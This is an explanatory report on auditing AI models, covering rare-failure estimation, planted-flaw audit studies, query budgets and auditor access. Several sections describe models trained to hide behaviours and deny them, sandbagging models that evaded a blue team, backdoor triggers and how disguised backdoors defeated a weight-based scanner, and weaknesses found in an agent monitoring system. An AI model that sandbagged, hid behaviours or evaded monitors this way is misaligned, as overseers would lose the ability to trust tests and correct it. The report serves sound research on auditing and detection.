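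In a network with several layers, the non-linear functions between layers distort the normal distribution. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracking this distortion in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The method calculates each unit's mean activation and how the activations vary together. For greater accuracy, it also calculates further measures of how far their distribution is from normal. It passes these figures from layer to layer without running the network on any input.

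In wide layers, each unit adds up many small contributions, so the sums roughly follow a normal distribution and a few measures are enough to describe them. The researchers prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a high enough required accuracy, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers networks with random weights and polynomial functions between the layers.

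The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports experiments on networks 256 units wide. With two hidden layers, the best versions of mechanistic estimation needed about 1,000 times less computation than sampling. With four, they needed 10 to 100 times less, but with eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to the paper, the method often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers haven't optimized the code.

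The advantage was greater for rare events. For four-layer models, the method estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 per cent, using as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs. Ordinary sampling would need more than six million runs to be that accurate, or about 1,100 times as much computation.

All these networks were untrained, with random weights. Training gives the weights structure, which can make some of the measures the method ignores important. The Alignment Research Center says handling trained networks is essential for practical use. But its public contest for better algorithms, which offers at least $100,000 in prizes, also uses random networks, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

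Wu and colleagues make what they call a bold conjecture, that calculation can match or beat any sampling method if the researcher also knows how training produced the weights. It would mean, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. If they are right that trained networks require this knowledge, an auditor using such a method would need the developer's training records as well as the weights.

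### How much access to the internals saves

Srivastava's bound for an auditor with a probe gave no evidence that access to a model's internals saves queries. The experiments with importance sampling do provide such evidence, but on trained language models they show a saving of only a factor of 10 to 20. This is far below the factor d from worst-case optimization theory, which is 150,528 for the image in the earlier example. The theory concerns the search for a function's lowest point, while importance sampling estimates a probability, so the theoretical factor is not a sound basis for predicting how much an audit would gain from white-box access.

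A 20-fold reduction in the number of responses needed would still be valuable. If it held for a failure that occurs once in a million responses to a given request, an auditor could estimate the failure's probability to within 10 per cent with five million responses instead of 100 million. The reduction might be larger for rarer failures, as it is in the idealized example, but nobody has tested this on a trained language model against a reliable reference.

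The saving also disappears when failures are rare because the inputs that trigger them are rare, since importance sampling over responses can't make those inputs appear sooner. If the model always fails on one input in a million, taking 500 samples for each of three million random inputs would require 1.5 billion responses, although one response per input, or three million in total, would have been enough.

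Failures with hidden triggers are even harder to estimate. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Making such a model refuse less often wouldn't necessarily make it act as though the year were 2032, and activations collected from other inputs may not show what happens when the trigger is active. A calculation from the weights could in principle account for the part of the network that checks the date, but no existing method can do this for a trained language model.

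## Audits of models with planted flaws

An auditor who estimates how often a failure occurs already knows which failure to look for. To test whether auditors can discover an unknown flaw, researchers plant one in a model and ask other people, or an AI agent, to find it. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, they can count how often auditors find it. If auditors with different access examine the same models, researchers can also compare the counts to see how much the access helped.

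A fair test needs sound models as well as flawed ones, since an auditor who calls every model flawed will never miss a flaw. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a language model with a hidden aim of exploiting errors in its reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. The teams had different levels of access, but four results are too few to show how much the access mattered. The game also had no sound models designed to mislead the teams, so it couldn't measure how easily they would raise false alarms.

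### Common flaws in models with few inputs

Queries alone can be enough to find a flaw when the flaw is common and the model is simple. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, using 25 facts recorded when the patients joined a trial. They also made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the rest had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary cut-off. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could write code that sent inputs to the model and received predictions, but it couldn't see inside the model.

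The audit found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 per cent. The three runs on each model always agreed, so it found the flaw in 23 of 24 models, with a 95 per cent interval of 80 to 99 per cent. It missed only the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

Several features made these flaws easy to find. The groups given too low a risk contained 6 to 13 per cent of patients, so a random sample of 49 patients would have at least a 95 per cent chance of including one of them. The change was also large enough to cut a predicted risk of 20 per cent to about 8 per cent, and the model returned exact numbers with no random variation. With 25 inputs, there are only 2,625 ways to choose one, two or three to vary together, while a language model can have more than two billion possible two-token triggers. The prompt also named the three kinds of problem to look for.

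The auditor wasn't short of queries either. A typical run used 12 calls to the tool, but each call could request predictions for a whole list of inputs. The study counts calls but not queries, so it doesn't show how few queries would have been enough.

The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check by program, 655, or 60 per cent, failed. The check required an average effect above a fixed size, and 412 of the failed reports described a real but smaller effect. Another 79 were true for at least 5 per cent of patients but not on average. The remaining 164, or 15 per cent of the checkable reports, described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model.

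The number of problems listed didn't indicate whether a model had a planted flaw. Runs on the clean models listed 17.3 problems on average, compared with 10.0 for the flawed ones, and 21 of the 24 runs on clean models listed at least one. The order was more useful, because when the auditor found the planted flaw, it listed that flaw first in 68 of 69 runs. On the clean models, the first problem listed passed the check in six runs and wasn't in the model in 11. An auditor with query access can test each listed problem with further queries, so these false alarms take some effort to rule out but needn't appear in the final audit report.

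A script written for the task found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. However, Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it, and the script used the same measures as the check.

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, varied the access GPT-6 Astra had when looking for planted relationships in simulated clinical networks with up to 38,401 weights. When it could run code, it found the relationship in all 27 runs with the weights and all 12 with predictions only. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. When it had the weights of a 3,457-weight network in its prompt but couldn't run code, it found the relationship only about two-thirds of the time.

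Liu and Yang conclude that such an audit wouldn't require a vendor to disclose its weights. That is reasonable for small models with smooth responses when queries are plentiful, because reading the weights would then save few queries. They also cite a study in which an auditor with few queries and no tools did worse than one that read the weights. They suggest that the budget for queries and computation determines the result, but the two studies used different models and flaws, so this remains a hypothesis.

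### AI agents with black-box and white-box tools

Language models have far more possible inputs, and their flaws may appear only in certain conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours.

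An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could write up to 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs.

The three best tools were all black-box. One had the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. Another had the model write the user's message instead of its own reply (53.2 per cent), and the third let the agent write the opening words of the model's reply (51.6 per cent). In each case, a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

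Some of the five white-box tools translated the model's activations into words or recognisable concepts, and others changed the activations to push the model towards honesty or confession. On the easiest group of models, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made little difference on another group and lowered success by three to four percentage points on the two groups with the strongest training against confession. Across all four groups, the average change was less than half a percentage point.

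Success rates for individual behaviours varied widely around this average. For one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, ordinary chat succeeded in one of 16 runs. A tool that listed the concepts active inside the model raised this to eight, and one that described activations in words raised it to 14, but two of the batch black-box tools each succeeded in 15. For the model that favoured Anthropic researchers, none of the white-box tools helped, while the tool that had the model write user messages succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the model.

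Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use good evidence. In one model that cheated on programming tests, a white-box tool pointed to concepts from competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A tool that pushed models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Its success rate was only 22.3 per cent. A more capable agent, or a person, might do better with the same information.

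The comparison also gave the black-box tools an advantage in queries. Three of the white-box tools returned results only for a fixed set of 50 generic prompts. With one call to a batch tool, the agent could send 100 new prompts, and neither the prompts nor the replies counted towards its 25,000 tokens. The results therefore show that the batch tools were more useful to this agent, but not that text reveals more per query than activations do.

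Sheshadri and colleagues describe the basic chat tools as similar to what most developers' interfaces offer. The more successful tools require control over the raw text that the model receives, which ordinary chat doesn't provide. An auditor could gain a lot from that control without seeing anything inside the model.

### Deliberate underperformance

The benchmark contains no sound models, and wrong guesses carry no penalty, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested for them directly. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the input contained a kind of password. The other three were sound, though two of them had odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A blue team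 then had to identify the sandbagging models.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in the activations. It judged one of the five models correctly, while calling every model sound would have given three correct answers. It flagged all three sound models and missed Cedar, a sandbagger that the red team had trained to imitate a weaker model. The blue team wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed.

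One of the false alarms concerned a copy of the small model that the blue team used as its trusted reference. The red team had made the copy look larger by adding layers that did nothing. The blue team expected a larger model to perform better and gave a 95 per cent probability that the copy was sandbagging.

The probes had given strong and correct signs of deception in Cedar, but the team didn't trust these signs enough to act on them. It had some reason for caution, because double negatives also set off the probes. The probes didn't work on Oak, the other sandbagger. The activations contained useful evidence about Cedar, but the team had no reliable way to tell it from the false signals.

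In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It judged two of the five models correctly. It identified Cedar as a sandbagger after training on a single correct answer from a test sharply raised the model's score, and it cleared one sound model. It still flagged the other two sound models and now missed Oak.

Oak underperformed only on computer-security tasks, and the team ran out of time before training it on any of these. Training on other tasks had no effect, which made Oak look sound. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one correct example of a security task would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points. Fine-tuning can therefore expose this kind of flaw, but the auditor has to train on the right task. Fine-tuning also raised one sound model's score by ten points on a science exam, so an improvement isn't proof of sandbagging.

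Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Training a model on a correct example gives an evaluator a better estimate of the most it can do, whether the model was hiding its ability or had been poorly prompted. But a regulator can't learn from this whether the model was trying to deceive anyone.

### Bringing back suppressed knowledge

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect in a test of models that were supposed to have lost some of their knowledge. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B. Before suppression, the model answered 70 per cent of the questions on a multiple-choice test correctly. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering with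 the model's activations or weights.

The best models from each of the eight methods scored 28 per cent on average after suppression, close to guessing. The most successful prompt attack on each model raised the average to 32 per cent, and the most successful tampering raised it to 61 per cent. An auditor who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was mostly gone.

Fine-tuning needed at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, one step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. The examples included biology papers, so the models could in principle have learned some of the answers during the test. But such a large gain from so little training suggests that the models still had most of the knowledge.

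Fine-tuning may recover knowledge that users who can't fine-tune a model will never reach, but the result may still help predict what they could reach with better prompts. Across 65 models, the stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64. Che and colleagues also tried a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can recover, but it isn't an upper limit, since the private attack did better on five models.

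Tests of this kind are becoming more standardized. *TamperBench* (2026) combines tampering attacks, defences, and measures of harm and usefulness in one toolkit, so researchers can compare models under the same conditions.

### Recovering triggers

Triggers are the planted flaws that queries are least likely to find, and auditors with access to the weights have had their clearest successes in finding them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that runs a suspect model from its files. Models tend to memorize the examples used to plant a backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then looks for phrases that make the model's output unusually predictable and capture an unusual share of its attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next token.

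The search is easier because many backdoors respond to part of the trigger or to an altered version of it. In some models, a single token was enough to activate the backdoor. If a backdoor required the exact trigger, a close guess would look the same as any other wrong guess, but ordinary training often produces backdoors that are less strict.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

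A trigger can also be a topic or a style. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. A score based on activations ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic.

Khilar's own method doesn't run the suspect model at all. It starts from the change that fine-tuning made to the weights:

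ΔW = W − W₀

Here W is a set of weights in the suspect model and W₀ is the same set in the model it was fine-tuned from. For each token t, the method calculates s(t), which measures how strongly the change acts on that token. These raw scores are of little use alone, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each score with those from several clean fine-tuned models:

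z(t) = (s(t) − mean of clean scores) / (standard deviation of clean scores)

The token with the highest z is the best candidate for part of the trigger. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, it was one of the trigger's tokens. Trying two-token triggers one at a time would take 1.2 billion queries on average, while this method needs none until the auditor tests the candidate.

The method flagged none of six clean models, but six are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 39 per cent, a test of six models would have a 5 per cent chance of producing no false alarms. The backdoored models were also small, with well under a billion parameters. Khilar cites earlier work in which a different method of detecting backdoors from weights was perfect on models with 1.5 billion parameters but not much better than guessing on models with 7 billion.

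Attackers who know about the method can defeat it. Khilar built 16 models in which the attacker left the scanned layers out of the training and then disguised this, and another eight in which the attacker penalized the suspicious pattern during training. The method recovered no triggers from the 24 models. In the second group, the backdoor always worked and the model's ordinary accuracy didn't fall. Attackers may therefore be able to avoid detection without cryptography, although these backdoors haven't been proven undetectable, unlike the ones described earlier.

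### What each kind of access added

The table groups the results by access. The success rates aren't comparable between tests, because the flaws and the definitions of success differ.

| Access | Test | Budget | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | Clinical models | Median 12 calls, many queries per call | 69 of 72 runs | 60% of checkable reports failed |
| Predictions only | Simulated clinical networks | 7 to 15 calls, many queries per call | 12 of 12 runs | 0 of 6 runs |
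| Ordinary chat | 14 hidden behaviours | 25,000 tokens written by the agent | 35.5% of runs | Not measured |
| Raw text, in batches | 14 hidden behaviours | 25,000 tokens written by the agent | 58.0% of runs | Not measured |
| Prompts, some found with gradients | Suppressed knowledge | – | Score rose from 28% to 32% | – |
| Activations, average of five tools | 14 hidden behaviours | 25,000 tokens written by the agent | About 35% of runs | Not measured |
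| Prompts and activation probes | Sandbagging | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 sandbaggers | 3 of 3 sound models |
| The same, then fine-tuning | Sandbagging | 80 more person-hours | 1 of 2 sandbaggers | 2 of 3 sound models |
| Changes to activations or weights | Suppressed knowledge | At most 16 steps for fine-tuning | Score rose from 28% to 61% | – |
| Weights and predictions | Simulated clinical networks | 7 to 15 calls, many queries per call | 27 of 27 runs | 0 of 15 runs |
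| Model files, run by a scanner | Triggers | 510 decoding settings | 36 of 41 models | None |
| Weights, without running the model | Triggers | No queries | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, 0 of 24 disguised ones | 0 of 6 models |
| Different for each team | Hidden objective | – | 3 of 4 teams | Not measured |

Gradients have the weakest record, though few of these studies tested them separately. Two of Che and colleagues' five prompt attacks used gradients to choose tokens, and even the best of the five recovered little of the suppressed knowledge. Khilar cites a public competition in which gradient-based searches recovered about 16 per cent of triggers, roughly what an auditor would get by trying random sentences. Both results fit the evidence from attacks on text, where gradients poorly predict the effect of changing a token. The sandbagging game can't show what gradients would have added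 alone, because its rules barred gradients and fine-tuning in the first phase and allowed training in the second.

Activations gave real evidence in several tests, but the auditors often couldn't interpret it. Activations can be much more reliable evidence once a trigger is present. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes that distinguished a backdoored model's imminent misbehaviour from its normal behaviour almost perfectly, without knowledge of the trigger. Such a probe could protect users by monitoring a deployed model, but it doesn't help an auditor who never sends the trigger, because there is then no misbehaviour to detect.

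Fine-tuning made the largest difference, but only for abilities that a model had but didn't show. The auditor also has to know which ability to train. None of these studies tested whether fine-tuning would expose a secret loyalty or a bias that the auditor hadn't thought of.

The methods that read weights also needed other versions of the model, which "white-box access" doesn't necessarily include. Khilar's method requires the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it. In the sandbagging game, the rules forbade the blue team from working out which models the red team had started from, because a comparison would have made the task easier. A developer could provide the weights of its final model but withhold the earlier versions that make those weights informative.

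No study here separately measured the effect of access to training data. Indirect evidence suggests it would help, because some of the most successful techniques got the model to reproduce traces of its training. Microsoft's scanner recovers memorized examples, and the model that favoured Anthropic researchers revealed that bias by writing messages from users who said they worked there. Raw-text prompts worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. An auditor with the data could search it directly, although a flaw that arises from many ordinary examples might not be visible in any one of them.

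### Planted flaws and natural ones

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of its activations, while a flaw that emerges from general training may be more spread out. Their results varied greatly with how the flaw was planted. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

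Planted flaws can also be harder to detect than flaws that arise on their own. The red team in the sandbagging game trained underperformance directly into its models, so they didn't need to reason about it. A model that decided for itself to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, but it might also resist fine-tuning better than the planted sandbaggers did. Taylor and colleagues consider both possibilities and don't claim to know which is more likely.

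Most of the planted flaws were also common. The clinical flaws affected large groups of patients, and some of the chatbots flattered users in ordinary conversation. Only the triggers resemble one-in-a-million failures, which are impractical to find by random sampling. But someone designed those triggers, whereas accidental failures may have no single phrase or token for a scanner to recover.

Flawed models may be far rarer in use than they were in these tests. In the clinical audit, 24 of 32 models had a planted flaw, and in the sandbagging game, two of five were sandbagging. If only one model in 100 had a serious flaw, a method that caught every flaw but had a 10 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about ten sound models for each flawed one. The models without planted flaws may still have other flaws. Some problems that GPT-6 Astra reported in the clinical models without planted flaws were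 real, and a doctor might want them corrected.

None of these studies gave auditors with different access the same limited number of queries. They limited working hours, tokens written by an agent or training steps, or set no limit that mattered. The experiments therefore can't show how many queries a gradient or a set of activations replaces. Measuring that would take many flawed models as well as a fixed query budget. Researchers would need about 370 independent audits at each level of access to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 35 to 45 per cent. The sandbagging game had one blue team and five models. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 896 audits with each set of tools, but these covered only 14 behaviours, so they provide much less evidence than 896 independent audits would.

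## The budgets and access that auditors get

Developers rarely give auditors a fixed number of queries. An auditor is more likely to get a few weeks, a rate limit, free tokens or a desk in the developer's office. Time, money and rate limits still restrict how many queries the auditor can run. If none of those queries produces a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, of about three divided by the number of queries.

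### What time and money buy

Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often have days rather than weeks to test a model. At ten queries a second, an auditor can send 4.3 million queries in five days. If the auditor draws them at random and sees no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate p is below about one in 1.4 million. After 28 days with no failures, that limit falls to about one in eight million.

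METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, had 28 days in early 2026 for a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It was assessing the risks from AI agents that work inside those companies, and an agent may spend hours on one task. If each run takes eight hours and the developer can host 1,000 runs at a time, an auditor could complete 84,000 runs in 28 days, and a clean result would limit p only to about one in 28,000. Supporting a limit of one in a million would take nearly 36,000 simultaneous runs for the whole period.

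Short queries can be cheap. The UK AI Security Institute's attack on a deployed safeguard took 660,000 queries and cost $330. At that price, three million queries would cost $1,500. If a larger model cost $5 per million input or output tokens, a 2,000-token query would cost one cent, and three million would cost $30,000.

Agent runs cost far more, partly because the model may have to process its earlier work again at every step. A run of 100 steps that each add 10,000 tokens produces a million-token transcript, which would cost $5 at $5 per million tokens. But if the developer charges full price for the whole history at every step, it bills for 10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) tokens, or 50.5 million, and the run costs about $250. Three million such runs would cost about $760 million. Developers can store the results of earlier steps and charge less for tokens the model has already processed, so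 the real cost should be between $5 and $250 a run.

METR's *Updates* reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If METR spent all of that on 2,000-token queries at one cent each, it could send 7.1 billion queries and put an upper bound on p of about one in 2.4 billion. If it bought agent runs at the full $250 instead, it could afford about 280,000, and the bound would be about one in 94,000. METR also has to pay its staff, so its real testing budget is much smaller.

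AI companies have also given METR access and tokens for its evaluations and research. Free tokens remove the cost to the auditor, but the company under audit then sets the query budget.

### Reading transcripts instead of sending queries

An auditor inside a company may not need to send many queries, because the company's own agents have already produced transcripts of real work that an AI judge can read. Using these transcripts avoids much of the mismatch between tests and real use, and makes it less likely that the model behaved differently because it detected a test.

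Suppose the judge can read 400 million tokens a minute, or 576 billion a day. If each transcript has 2,000 tokens, it reads 288 million transcripts a day, and finding no failures would limit p to about one in 96 million. If each transcript has a million tokens, it reads 576,000 a day, and the limit is about one in 192,000. In either case, a day's reading would cost $2.9 million at $5 per million tokens, so an outside auditor could afford it only if the developer supplied the computing power.

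| Budget | Clean queries, runs or transcripts | Upper limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| Ten queries a second for five days | 4.3 million | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Ten queries a second for 28 days | 24 million | 1 in 8 million |
| 1,000 eight-hour agent runs at a time for 28 days | 84,000 | 1 in 28,000 |
| $71 million of 2,000-token queries | 7.1 billion | 1 in 2.4 billion |
| $71 million of 100-step agent runs at full price | 280,000 | 1 in 94,000 |
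| One day's reading, 2,000-token transcripts | 288 million | 1 in 96 million |
| One day's reading, million-token transcripts | 576,000 | 1 in 192,000 |
| Six people reading 50 transcripts a day for 30 days | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 |

The limits have 95 per cent confidence and assume independent samples and a judge that misses nothing.

The two rows for one day's reading cover the same number of tokens, and they differ partly because of the units. A million-token run gives an agent many more opportunities to misbehave than a short chat does. If the failure could occur at any moment, 576 billion tokens of agent runs are as informative as 576 billion tokens of chat, and the auditor should state the rate per token or per action. But some failures may occur only late in a long task, for example after an agent has spent hours failing to get past a restriction. For those failures, how informative the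 audit is depends on the number of long runs.

At this scale the judge becomes the main difficulty. A judge that raises one false alarm per 1,000 harmless transcripts would flag 288,000 of the short transcripts every day. Six people who each check 50 flags a day could keep up only if the false-alarm rate were about one in a million. If the judge catches only one real failure in five, the limit for the short transcripts rises from one in 96 million to one in 19 million.

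A developer may also want to claim that its agents have never done something, but a sample can't support that claim. Suppose one of a company's million transcripts records an attempt to disable a monitor. An auditor who reads a random half of them has a 50 per cent chance of reading that one, and needs to read 950,000 for a 95 per cent chance. At 576,000 long transcripts a day, the judge could read all of them in less than two days. The claim could then be wrong only if the judge missed something or the records were incomplete.

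### The case for deeper access

In 2024, Casper and colleagues made the best-known early case that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They argued that white-box access lets auditors run stronger attacks, interpret the model better and fine-tune it. They also argued that information about training and deployment helps auditors examine how the developer built the model and choose better tests.

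Experiments on language models since then support the case for fine-tuning better than the case for gradients or activations.

When deeper access would only save queries, a developer can offer more queries instead. For a one-in-a-million failure, using deeper access for importance sampling might reduce the number of responses needed from 100 million to five million. At one cent per response, that saves $950,000. A company worried about its weights leaking might prefer to pay that amount, and the auditor's estimate would be just as precise.

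Brute-force querying is impractical for finding hidden triggers. Testing three-token triggers one at a time takes 56 trillion queries on average, which would cost $560 billion at one cent per query. Scanners that use the model's weights have found many ordinary triggers without such a search, though they can miss triggers that the attacker has disguised.

Other arguments for access don't concern the number of queries. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, while the risks depend on how developers use and control the models internally. It proposes embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside the developer with access close to an employee's. It recommends that they examine at least how developers monitor their internal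 agents, what the agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned with their developers' intentions.

A test of OpenAI's monitoring shows why auditors need inside access to find some problems. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to watch its agents for misbehaviour, and found several new weaknesses. METR's full report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, adds that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. An auditor could not have learned this by querying a finished model, because the gap was in the company's procedures and the model might have given the same answers either way.

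Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. All four concern subversion, meaning a model's attempt to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control. Sending the model more queries helps directly with only one of them.

| Claim | Evidence an auditor could use | What a larger query budget adds |
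|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data, reward rules and transcripts from training | Very little, because queries show behaviour and not what caused it |
| Strong tests found no tendency towards subversion | The developer's tests and the auditor's own | A lower limit on p for the test population |
| No model attempted subversion in internal use | Complete records of the agents' work | Nothing, unless the auditor spends it on reading the records |
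| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | Staged cases that the monitors should catch | A better estimate of the monitors' sensitivity |

An auditor can test the monitors with fairly few cases. If they catch all 300 staged examples of subversive reasoning, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that they miss less than about 1 per cent of cases of that kind. It is harder to stage examples that resemble what a capable model would write. A model with information about the monitors may also reason in ways that nobody thought to stage.

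A low failure rate in tests is weak evidence of how a model will behave in use if the model recognises the tests, or if the developer has trained it on something similar. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks. An auditor could send ten times as many queries of the same type without resolving this doubt, but might resolve it in an afternoon by looking at the training data.

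Investigators also need inside information after an incident. To learn what an agent did and whether anyone could have stopped it, they have to see the logs. New queries can show how the same model behaves in a similar situation, which helps them judge whether the failure will happen again. In July 2026, METR published a proposal on the access such investigations might require.

### Theft, trade secrets, cost and independence

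Security is the most direct reason to limit access, because every auditor who holds a copy of the weights is another target for thieves, and a company can't recall a stolen model. If five auditors each had a 2 per cent chance of having their copy stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 10 per cent.

Attackers already target auditors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March and used a large amount of credit. In May, others systematically probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group reached sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. A key to gradients or unreleased models would have been worth much more than the stolen one, which only gave access to models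 anyone could pay to use.

These incidents are an argument against sending weights to auditors, but not against letting auditors work on weights that stay with the developer. GovAI argues that embedded assessors can get deeper access under stronger security controls because they work within the developer's own systems.

Trade secrets are harder to protect in this way, because people remember what they read. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to show the information to evaluators, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

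The first results show that auditors may be unable to publish much of the evidence they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it especially important for readers to see. The public now has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement if METR is competent and independent.

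Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks that rules for financial auditors would probably bar METR from such work. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

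The point about authority seems stronger to me than the point about social ties—

METR published the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring despite such ties, but it couldn't have found them if OpenAI had refused to let it in.

Funding raises a similar problem. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding their work. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Accenture has the staff that METR lacks, but it also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has its own interest in their trusting the technology.

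### Running the auditor's tools on the developer's machines

An auditor can use a model's gradients, activations or weights without taking a copy of them. In the simplest design, the auditor writes a program and tests it on an openly available model. The developer checks the program and runs it on the audited model, and the auditor receives only the results. For importance sampling, the program would alter the model's activations, draw responses, weight each one and return the estimated failure probability with a few examples.

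The developer can then limit how much data leaves its machines. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If the auditor's program can send out only one megabyte a day, copying the whole model would take about 383 years. A megabyte is still enough for a long report and hundreds of example prompts.

An interface that returns raw numbers needs more care. Anyone who receives the gradient of 3x₁ − 2x₂ has both of its weights, and therefore the whole model. Large networks are harder to recover, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* showed that even grey-box access can leak weights. It extracted the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 by querying them through the company's public interface. A developer can reduce the risk by returning only what the audit needs, such as the ten most promising token swaps instead of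 the gradient for all 48,262 possible swaps.

This design lets the developer learn what the auditor is looking for, and the developer could prepare the model accordingly. The auditor also has to check that the program ran on the model that users get. An investigation of a model's internals usually takes many rounds, because the auditor uses each result to choose the next test. If the developer takes one working day to approve each program, a six-week audit allows only 30 rounds. Embedded assessors can work faster because they use the developer's computers directly, but they depend more on the developer's goodwill.

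### From access to evidence

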